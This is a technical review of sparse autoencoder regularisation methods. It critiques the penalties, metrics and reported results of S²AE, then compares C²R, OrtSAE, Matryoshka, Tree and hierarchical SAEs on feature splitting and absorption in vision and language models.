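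### Gates and shrinkage

Liao and colleagues introduced the gates to avoid the shrinkage that an ℓ1 penalty causes. A gate has the same value for an activation of 0.1 as for one of 10, so shrinking an activation doesn't lower the penalty until the activation reaches zero.

The gates also prevent copying a latent at half strength from lowering the exclusive penalty. Each copy now counts in full, so copying doubles both terms, as the last row of the table shows.

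However, the derivative of a gate is zero for active latents, so it can't guide training. Reducing an activation from 3 to 2.9, for example, leaves the gate at 1. The usual solution is a straight-through estimator, which uses the true gate to compute the loss but substitutes an artificial derivative when updating the weights. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), this derivative is nonzero only for scores close to a latent's threshold, and training uses it to move the threshold. S²AE instead uses a derivative of 1 for every activation, as though the gate were the activation.

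This choice brings back the shrinkage. If a latent fires on one patch in a region, the group term pushes its activation down at a constant rate, as an ℓ1 penalty would. The gates do stop the exclusive term from pushing harder on latents with larger activations. But Liao and colleagues state that the penalties target how often latents fire and not how strongly, which is true of the loss but not of the updates.

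*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared several remedies for shrinkage and found that TopK gave the best trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. S²AE uses TopK, so only the added penalties can cause shrinkage, and its accurate reconstructions suggest that the effect is small.

The artificial derivative also shows how S²AE removes stray activations. If a latent fires on n patches in a region, each of those activations receives a downward push of

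(A + 2Bt) / √n

where A and B are the weights of the group and exclusive terms. Suppose the "hat" latent fires on 16 patches of the hat and on one patch of the suit in another region. The push on the suit patch is then four times as strong as the push on each hat patch. The suit patch will probably drop out first, unless the latent is much more active there.

Both terms divide by √n, so they favor the same patches within a latent. Across latents, the group term pushes on all of them equally, while the exclusive term pushes in proportion to t. Neither term affects patches where the latent is off, so if a latent covers only half of a banana, the penalties don't directly encourage it to cover the rest. It has to learn that from the reconstruction error, perhaps after another latent has stopped firing there.

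### The balance between the two terms

The printed settings make the exclusive term weak. The group term's coefficient is 0.01, and the formula averages that term over the 20 regions, so A = 0.0005. The exclusive term's coefficient is 0.1, but the formula averages that term over all 114,688 latents, so 2Bt is about 0.0000017t. The two pushes are equal only when t is about 287.

No latent could get near that value in an image of ordinary size. If an image has 400 patches, t is at most √(20 × 400), or about 89, even for a latent that fires on every patch. A latent that fills one region of 20 patches has t ≈ 4.5, and the exclusive term pushes on it only about 1/64 as hard as the group term. With these settings, adding the exclusive term should have changed very little.

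The experiments show a large effect, so training may have used different constants. Dropping both averages doesn't explain the results, because the exclusive push would then be about 90 times the group push for the same latent. Adding the group term should then have changed very little, but each term made a clear difference when added to the other. The training code would show which scaling Liao and colleagues used, and is worth checking before reusing their coefficients.

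*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* sums over latents instead of averaging. With its scaling, 20 regions, and coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1, the two penalties would push equally hard on a latent that fills exactly one region. This balance seems more sensible because the exclusive penalty would dominate only once a latent spread beyond a single region.

### What each penalty contributed

Liao and colleagues trained versions with neither penalty, with each one alone and with both. They compared the versions on two measures that use the overlap between two sets, which is the number of members in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

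- Alignment compares the patches that activate a latent with each region of the image and keeps the best overlap. The score is the average over active latents.
- Consistency compares the sets of latents that are active on two patches of the same region. The score is the average over pairs of patches and regions.

| Penalties | Alignment | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
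| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty accounts for all the gain in alignment. Adding the group penalty reduces that gain by about 30%. On its own, the group penalty hardly affects alignment and slightly improves consistency. The results are single values with no measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

With both penalties, consistency is 23% lower than with no penalty. Liao and colleagues call the combination balanced because the group penalty recovers about 60% of the consistency that the exclusive penalty removes. One stated purpose of the group penalty was to make the patches of a region activate a shared set of latents, but patches in the full S²AE share fewer latents than they do with no penalty. If two patches each have 256 active latents, an overlap of 0.199 means they share about 85. With 195 active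 latents each and an overlap of 0.153, they share about 52.

S²AE may lower consistency without breaking up objects. Some latents may respond to a property of the whole image, such as its style or lighting. These latents add to the overlap between any two patches, so removing them would lower consistency. They also have the largest t, so the exclusive penalty pushes on them hardest. Liao and colleagues could have checked this by measuring the overlap between patches in different regions. If that overlap also fell, the loss of image-wide latents would be a likely cause.

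The alignment score has a more serious weakness because it uses regions from the same clustering procedure as the training penalties. Liao and colleagues call these regions ground truth. In their main comparison, on 5,000 images, alignment rose by an average of 0.06 across the four layers, and from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15. This shows that the penalties fit latents to the regions, but not that the regions correspond to concepts. Object outlines drawn by people, such as the COCO outlines that Chang and Krutsylo used, would provide an independent test.

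Even with better outlines, the alignment measure would still tend to score split latents higher. A latent that fires on two benches in separate regions of equal size has an alignment of 0.5, because each region contains half of the latent's patches. If two latents each fired on one of the benches, both would score 1. Consistency would stay the same, so neither score would fall because of the split.

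### Fewer active latents

S²AE also activates fewer latents, between 180 and 215 depending on the layer, while the standard SAE always activates 256. The average reduction is 60.81 latents, or about 24%. TopK still allows 256, so the penalties presumably pushed many scores to zero or below, leaving fewer than 256 positive ones.

Both kinds of SAE explain more than 99% of the variance at every layer, but their errors could still differ substantially. For example, an SAE that misses 0.8% of the variance has four times the error of one that misses 0.2%.

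The lower count makes the monosemanticity scores harder to interpret, because sparser SAEs tend to score higher anyway. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, SAEs trained on CLIP had these average scores:

| Active latents allowed | 50 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Variance explained | 74.9% | 66.8% | 60.6% | 31.3% |

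Those SAEs were much sparser than S²AE and used a different model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, Liao and colleagues don't report results for a standard SAE limited to about 195 active latents, which would have been a fairer comparison for S²AE than one with 256. Without it, we can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the penalties' structure and how much from sparsity alone.

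### Scores for images and text

To interpret each latent, Liao and colleagues collected the ten images and ten captions that best represent it. They hid everything except the patches or words on which the latent fires and a narrow margin around them. One AI model described each image, and another summarised the descriptions as a concept or reported that they had nothing in common. A latent with a concept for both images and text counts as multimodal.

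They then calculated the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, using embeddings from SigLIP2 for both images and text. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the standard SAE and the second is for S²AE:

| Layer | Multimodal latents, images | Multimodal latents, text | Vision-only latents, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.510 → 0.546 | 0.872 → 0.896 | 0.495 → 0.517 |
| 10 | 0.501 → 0.534 | 0.868 → 0.903 | 0.487 → 0.445 |
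| 15 | 0.492 → 0.518 | 0.869 → 0.881 | 0.479 → 0.441 |
| 20 | 0.490 → 0.501 | 0.862 → 0.875 | 0.470 → 0.454 |

Multimodal latents improved at every layer, in both text and images. Liao and colleagues suggest that cleaner visual concepts also make the shared latents clearer in text. The gains are only 0.011 to 0.036, and the score poorly predicts how people would judge a single pair of latents when the difference is that small. Averaging over thousands of latents can reveal smaller differences than comparing a single pair can, but a person looking at individual latents might not notice them.

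The text scores are much higher than the image scores, which Liao and colleagues take as evidence that SAEs find visual concepts harder to learn. But the two scales aren't directly comparable, because ten captions can contain exactly the same word, while ten photographs of dogs all differ. Scoring random pairs of images and random pairs of captions would show how much of the gap comes from the embeddings.

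At layers 10 to 20, vision-only latents became less monosemantic and made up a larger share of the identified latents. At layer 15, their share rose from 27.2% to 58.1%, while the share of multimodal latents fell from 68.1% to 40.4%. The improvement in multimodal latents could therefore come partly from latents changing category. If latents with mixed visual meanings lost their text concept and became vision-only, the average for the remaining multimodal latents would rise even if no latent had improved.

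Combining the two categories according to their shares avoids this problem. The next table gives the average image score for all latents with a visual concept. It also shows the share of identified latents whose image and text concepts match:

| Layer | Image score, both categories | Matching image and text concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.507 → 0.538 | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 0.498 → 0.489 | 25.2% → 17.6% |
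| 15 | 0.488 → 0.473 | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 0.484 → 0.481 | 20.2% → 17.5% |

S²AE improves both numbers at layer 5 and lowers both at the other three layers. Liao and colleagues report that consistency between images and text rises at every layer, for example from 32.2% to 34.8% at layer 15, but this is a percentage of the multimodal latents, and there are fewer of those.

Losing multimodal latents can be helpful, because most of them have unrelated meanings in the two modalities. One S²AE latent responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to urban skylines in images and to Pomeranians in text. At layer 15, the share of latents with mismatched concepts fell from 46% to 26%, but the share with matching concepts also fell by about a third.

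The standard for a match is loose. An AI model rates the similarity of the two concepts from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0 counts as a match. In the model's instructions, a chihuahua and a malamute are an example of a pair rated 0.5. About two thirds of multimodal latents fail even this test, in both S²AE and the standard SAE.

Other parts of the procedure can hide polysemantic latents. Liao and colleagues rank images by multiplying a latent's average activation by its overlap with the best-matching region. This favours images where the latent fits a region well over those where it fires on scattered patches. The model that summarises the descriptions may also ignore up to two exceptions, so a latent that responds to koalas in eight images and trucks in two could still count as a koala latent.

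Describing each image before summarising helps to name latents. At layer 5, this two-step procedure identified a concept for 98.8% of the standard SAE's latents, compared with 66.4% when a single model summarised the images directly. For a latent that responds to Big Ben in captions, direct summarisation found nothing in common among the images, while the two-step procedure found a tall, ornate clock tower. But these rates don't measure whether the names are correct, and some of the latents that the direct method rejected may have had no single meaning.

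### Finer concepts or split ones

Liao and colleagues also give examples in which S²AE makes finer distinctions. In one photograph, the standard SAE has a latent for people in general, while S²AE has latents that separate the individuals. In another, S²AE has one latent for a cat and another for the cat's body.

A latent for one person in an image could represent a finer concept, such as children or people in red coats, or just a fragment of "person" that covers whoever stands on the left. The exclusive term rewards both equally, and the encoder could use position or background to tell two people apart.

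Splitting could also explain the loss of multimodal latents. A caption may mention "people" only once, and a single latent is enough to represent the word. If several latents each represent some of the people in photographs, most of those latents would have no counterpart in the text. This would increase the share of vision-only latents, which rose at all four layers. Liao and colleagues didn't test for splitting, so this is a guess.

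Looking at other photographs would help distinguish the two cases. A latent for children should fire on children wherever they stand, while a fragment's firing would depend on position or another incidental detail. Researchers could also adapt Chanin and colleagues' splitting test and use labelled patches of people to check whether a probe needs more latents in S²AE than in the standard SAE.

Pach and colleagues' check for duplicate latents would need to compare patches as well as images. They compared the 16 images that most strongly activate each latent and found that only 20 of about 75 million pairs of latents had an overlap above 0.5. Comparing only whole images would treat latents for two people who always appear together as duplicates. Comparing patches too would distinguish these latents, since they would fire on different patches of the same photographs. Both versions of the check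 would miss fragments that fire in different photographs, so finding those would still require labels.

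## Splitting and absorption in language models

Liao and colleagues did not measure splitting or absorption, but researchers working on language models have measured both for several kinds of SAE, mostly with the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues. They have tested a form of the group penalty, but apparently not the exclusive penalty.

### A group penalty for similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, apply the group penalty to each latent's activations on a batch of inputs. This grouping favours merging latents whether or not they share a concept. Their method, C²R (cross-sample consistency regularization), therefore penalizes only latents with similar dictionary directions, which are more likely to be pieces of one concept:

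C²R penalty = average over latents i of ρᵢ² × (‖zᵢ‖₂ + ‖zₙ‖₂)

Here n is the latent whose direction is most similar to latent i's, ‖zᵢ‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of latent i's activations over the batch, and ρᵢ is the cosine between the two latents' directions, with negative values set to zero. The factor ρᵢ² acts as a gate, so latents with perpendicular directions add nothing to each other's penalty.

The C²R formula has no term for latents firing together, although Jin and colleagues describe it as a penalty on the co-activation of similar latents. If two similar latents each fire once at strength 1, their norms add up to 2 whether they fire on the same input or on different ones. A true co-activation penalty would not affect full absorption, because in that case the two latents never fire together.

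### The condition for reducing absorption

The theory behind C²R uses a general and a specific latent, like "starts with S" and "short". Let α be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Let A be the sum of the general concept's squared strengths on inputs where it appears alone, and B the same sum for the specific concept. The two norms then add up to more as absorption increases, provided that

α ≥ 1 / (√(A/B) + 1)

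Below this threshold, a little more absorption lowers the sum. For example, suppose a batch contains "short" once and 81 other words that start with S, and every concept has strength 1. Then A = 81, B = 1 and the threshold is 0.1:

| Absorption | ℓ1 | Sum of norms | Sum of norms × gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.00 | 10.06 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 82.90 | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82.41 | 10.41 | 5.21 |

The ℓ1 penalty is lowest with full absorption, but the sum of norms is lowest at the threshold, where the general latent keeps 90% of its strength on "short".

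Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs of general and absorbing latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Absorption was above the threshold in 88.1% of them, so the sum of norms would push it down. The other pairs had little absorption to remove. The median ratio A/B was about 82, which gives a threshold of 0.10.

However, this condition leaves out the gate, which has a larger effect. In the example, full absorption raises the sum of norms by less than 4%, but raises the gated penalty from 0 to 5.21. Almost all the pressure against absorption comes from the angle between the directions. When the gate is included, the penalty in the example is lowest with no absorption, so the threshold no longer applies.

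The comparison across inputs is also weak for rare latents. In the main experiments, about 100 of 65,536 latents fire on each token, so the average latent would fire about three times in a batch of 2,048 tokens. For a latent that fires only once, the ℓ2 norm equals the ℓ1 norm.

### What C²R changed

Jin and colleagues added C²R to a BatchTopK SAE and trained it on 500 million tokens of web text. They compared it with OrtSAE, which penalizes similar directions, and with a Matryoshka SAE, which has to reconstruct each activation from a small set of latents alone and also from larger sets that contain the small one. When the SAE uses only the small set, specific latents outside it can't substitute for the general latents in it.

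The table shows averages over five training runs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 95% confidence intervals for the two main measures:

| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Similarity | Interpretability | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.333 | 0.931 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.187 | 0.931 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.930 | 0.9615 |
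| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.931 | 0.9628 |

Latents per letter is the number of pieces that the splitting test finds. Similarity is the average cosine between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbour. Jin and colleagues use it to measure composition, in which one latent stands for a combination such as "red square" and so overlaps with the latents for "red" and "square". To measure interpretability, one AI model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. The output score measures how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, and a perfect score is 1.

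C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds compared with BatchTopK, without harming reconstruction. It also reduced absorption from 0.147 to 0.041 in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was only 0.007 to begin with.

The evidence on splitting is much weaker. Across 26 letters, BatchTopK used an average of 2.5 extra latents and C²R used one, but their confidence intervals overlap. In Qwen3-8B, all four methods had identical scores. The test can also miss concepts that an SAE has divided into many small pieces.

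Similarity scores also call for caution, because C²R and OrtSAE both reduce similarity directly during training. A low score therefore mainly shows that the training worked. By a rough calculation, 65,536 random directions in the same space would score about 0.09, slightly better than either method's score.

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. Jin and colleagues rank C²R first among methods that preserve reconstruction, but its output score differs from that of the Matryoshka SAE by only 0.003. At layer 20, the two had equal output scores, and the Matryoshka SAE still had less absorption (0.021 compared with 0.026 for C²R).

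C²R also helped when the researchers set a few latents to zero to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions. BatchTopK scored 0.035 on this task, C²R scored 0.105 and the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.117.

### The group penalty without its gate

One of Jin and colleagues' variations comes close to a test of the plain group penalty. They removed the gate, so that the penalty applied to latents however different their directions were:

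| Version | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Similarity | Interpretability | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.199 | 1.12 | 0.332 | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| C²R | 0.059 | 1.08 | 0.099 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| C²R without the gate | 0.052 | 1.19 | 0.433 | 0.987 | 0.844 |

Without the gate, absorption stayed low but reconstruction became much worse. Splitting did not fall, although this penalty favours merging according to the earlier arithmetic.

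The penalty may have been too strong. At cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, the gate multiplies the penalty by 0.01 to 0.09. Removing the gate without lowering the penalty weight would make the penalty roughly 10 to 100 times larger, and Jin and colleagues don't mention lowering the weight. A fair test of the plain group penalty would use several weights.

The version without the gate also had the highest interpretability score but the worst reconstruction, so latents can be easy to describe while leaving out much of what the model represents.

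### Competition between directions

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes similar latent directions without using activations. The penalty is the average, over all latents, of the squared largest cosine between a latent's direction and any other latent's. To save time, the method randomly divides the latents into eight sets at each step and searches only within each set. C²R uses the same shortcut.

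OrtSAE's penalty works differently from one on joint activation. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and both fire on the word "short". OrtSAE's penalty is zero, while an exclusive penalty on the two activations is 4. Under full absorption, the "short" direction contains the "starts with S" direction and has a cosine of 0.71 with it. OrtSAE's penalty then rises to 0.5, while the exclusive penalty falls to 2.

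If the direction for "short" can't contain "starts with S", the general "starts with S" latent has to supply that part, so competition between directions encourages the two latents to fire together. Competition between activations instead encourages a single latent to represent both features.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, about 70 of them active per token. These are their results at layer 20 of two models:

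| SAE | Gemma-2-2B: absorption | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | Llama-3-8B: absorption | Llama-3-8B: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% | 0.148 | 76.9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 81.1% | 0.022 | 72.2% |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% | 0.070 | 76.2% |

OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half and explained almost as much variance as BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE again had the least absorption, but its loss of accuracy is clearer here than in Jin and colleagues' output scores.

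Korznikov and colleagues measured composition by training a second, smaller SAE on the dictionary directions. If the second SAE can rebuild them from a few shared parts, many of the original latents are probably combinations. On Gemma-2-2B, the second SAE explained 49% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 34% in OrtSAE's. The lower figure suggests that OrtSAE's latents are less composite, but meaningless directions spread evenly through the space would also be hard to rebuild from shared parts.

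The same problem affects their count of new latents. They found that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.2 in the BatchTopK SAE, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had no such counterpart in OrtSAE. Some of the 9% may be new concepts, but a random direction would also be counted as new by this measure.

In one example, a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" had nearly the same direction as a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. We would expect to see this in the dictionary if OrtSAE had undone absorption. To confirm this, we would also need to know that the latent for royal titles fires on "Queen".

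### Combining C²R with OrtSAE

C²R had a lower absorption rate than OrtSAE in all six settings where Jin and colleagues compared them. The settings covered three models, two layers of Gemma and different training texts. Although the intervals overlap in the main comparison, such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

C²R also kept the directions further apart than OrtSAE in all six settings, and the gap in absorption tended to be larger where the gap in similarity was larger. In Llama-3-8B, similarity was 0.082 for C²R and 0.120 for OrtSAE, and absorption was 0.041 and 0.098. In one Gemma run, similarity was 0.099 and 0.105, and absorption was almost equal, at 0.059 and 0.061. A stronger OrtSAE penalty might therefore match C²R without any norm across inputs.

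Adding C²R to OrtSAE lowered absorption from 0.061 to 0.052, latents per letter from 1.12 to 1.04, and similarity from 0.105 to 0.066. The drop in absorption is small compared with the variation between training runs. The drop in latents per letter is larger than that variation but amounts to only two latents across the 26 letters.

The norms do seem to help C²R keep fewer dead latents than OrtSAE has. C²R scales the pressure on directions by how active the latents are, so it pushes less on latents that rarely fire, whereas OrtSAE pushes on them all equally. In Jin and colleagues' SAEs, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.9% for C²R and 0.06% for BatchTopK.

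Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalize overlap between latents' directions to try to change one concept without disturbing others. Their penalty adds up the squared overlaps between all pairs in a random sample of 1,024 latents, instead of using only each latent's nearest neighbour. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while Gemma 2 2B solved an arithmetic problem. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer. Their experiments test interventions like this one, so they don't show whether the penalty reduces splitting or absorption.

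*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) penalizes latents that a second SAE can break down into simpler parts, using a measure of composition like Korznikov and colleagues' as a training objective.

### Cheaper groups for general concepts

The exponentially weighted group-sparse autoencoder (EWG-SAE) groups latents instead of inputs. In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty weight from each group to the next, so the last group's weight is a sixteenth of the first's. They presented the method at an ICLR 2025 workshop on building trust in language models.

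We can check the idea with the "short" example by assuming an ℓ1 penalty within each group and directions of length 1. Absorption saves the cost of the general latent, so it becomes less attractive when that latent is cheap:

| Position of the general latent | Absorption with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|
| Same group as the specific latent | 100% |
| One group cheaper | 58% |
| Two groups cheaper | 26% |
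| Four groups cheaper | 6% |

General concepts occur more often than specific ones, so putting them in groups with lower penalties reduces the total penalty more. But some absorption remains even in the best case, and the incentive for full absorption remains whenever the general and specific latents end up in the same group or the general latent ends up in a group with a higher penalty.

Li and Ren's abstract reports reduced absorption and state-of-the-art reconstruction but gives no figures for either. It also cites negative correlations between groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. This is strange evidence, since a general latent and its specific latents should fire together. If they are in different groups, a negative correlation could equally indicate absorption.

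In an independent test, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained EWG-SAE and several other kinds of SAE on image representations from three vision encoders. They linked a general "parent" latent to a specific "child" latent if the parent usually fired when the child did, then checked whether the pairs behaved like a hierarchy. EWG-SAE was no better than an ordinary TopK SAE and often slightly worse. The result may not carry over to text, but it leaves little support for the method beyond the claims in the EWG-SAE abstract.

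### Letting parent and child fire together

A more direct way to prevent absorption is to require the parent to fire whenever the child does. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each child latent to a parent and sets the child to zero on any input where the parent is inactive. The parent's layer must also reconstruct the activation without the child. If the parent latent "starts with S" did not fire on "short", this reconstruction would lose the information about the first letter.

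Some child latents become dead because their parents rarely fire. During training, Cao and colleagues periodically move dead children to parents with larger total errors, where more detail would be useful, but many latents remain dead.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents showed about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs. A child latent in a Tree SAE can fire only if its assigned parent fires, but a latent elsewhere in the tree can still absorb the parent's concept. Even a very weak parent activation satisfies this rule.

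Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, use a similar idea in their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE). They treat "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" direction and a second direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The H-SAE works in three steps:

1. An ordinary TopK SAE chooses 32 general latents, such as "dog".
2. Each chosen latent switches on its own small SAE, which has 16 or 64 specific latents.
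3. Each small SAE keeps only its strongest latent, such as "corgi", and adds it to the reconstruction.

On layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, the H-SAE had less absorption than a TopK SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened. Part of the improvement may come from the number of active latents. The H-SAE can activate 64 latents per token across both levels, and SAEs with more active latents tend to absorb less.

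It also used more similar latents for the same sentence in different languages. Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest general latents on the last token of each sentence. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. This suggests a little less splitting by language.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) take a less rigid approach in *From Atoms to Trees*. They train several SAEs together and learn the links between parent and child latents, with an added loss that aligns linked latents.

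Features that fire together don't necessarily form a meaningful hierarchy. In Grandien and colleagues' image experiments, H-SAE children were rarely more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. Muchane and colleagues' text examples look much better, with "divorce" and "engagement" under "marriage", but these examples were selected.

Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent tends to weaken as the child gets stronger. They found it in Matryoshka SAEs and H-SAEs. The standard absorption rate misses it because the parent never reaches zero.

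### Competition and hierarchy

A penalty on joint activation works against all these designs. "Dog" and "corgi" should both be active on a picture of a corgi, but as with "short", the penalty is lower if "corgi" absorbs "dog".

The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* treats a pair of latents as a possible sign of absorption if they affect the model in similar ways but never fire on the same token. A penalty on joint activation would produce more pairs like this.

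Matching-pursuit SAEs offer some indirect evidence about exclusive penalties. They choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, so once one latent has fired, another with a similar direction has little left to explain. Cao and colleagues found that these SAEs had the best reconstruction in their comparison, but clearly more splitting and absorption than TopK. On CLIP image embeddings, Grandien and colleagues found no parent–child pairs in matching-pursuit SAEs when they searched by joint activation. Matching pursuit is a selection rule, not an exclusive penalty, so other features of the method could explain these results.

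Competition makes more sense between siblings, such as "corgi" and "greyhound", because a dog is usually only one of them. The H-SAE already enforces this by keeping only one specific latent active for each general one. In Tree SAEs, siblings fired together less than 3% of the time even without a penalty, although rare latents seldom fire together anyway.

An exclusive penalty could encourage the same pattern if each group contained only siblings. With "dog" and "corgi" in separate groups, the penalty is 2 with either no absorption or full absorption, but 1.5 halfway between. So separating parents from children would remove the reward for full absorption but leave one for partial absorption.

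Siblings are hard to tell from parents before the SAE has learned either. Similarity between directions doesn't distinguish them, because a child that has absorbed its parent resembles the parent, and two siblings that have both absorbed the parent resemble each other. Tree SAEs and H-SAEs avoid the problem by fixing which latents can be parents and letting training determine what they represent.

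There appears to be no published study that trains an SAE on language-model text with an exclusive penalty and measures splitting or absorption. The closest work, by Liao and colleagues, uses images. Jin and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt by replacing each latent's ℓ2 norm over the batch with its squared ℓ1 norm. The earlier arithmetic predicts that this change would increase splitting, especially of common concepts. The version without the gate would be the better test, since the gate alone seems to account for much of C²R's effect.
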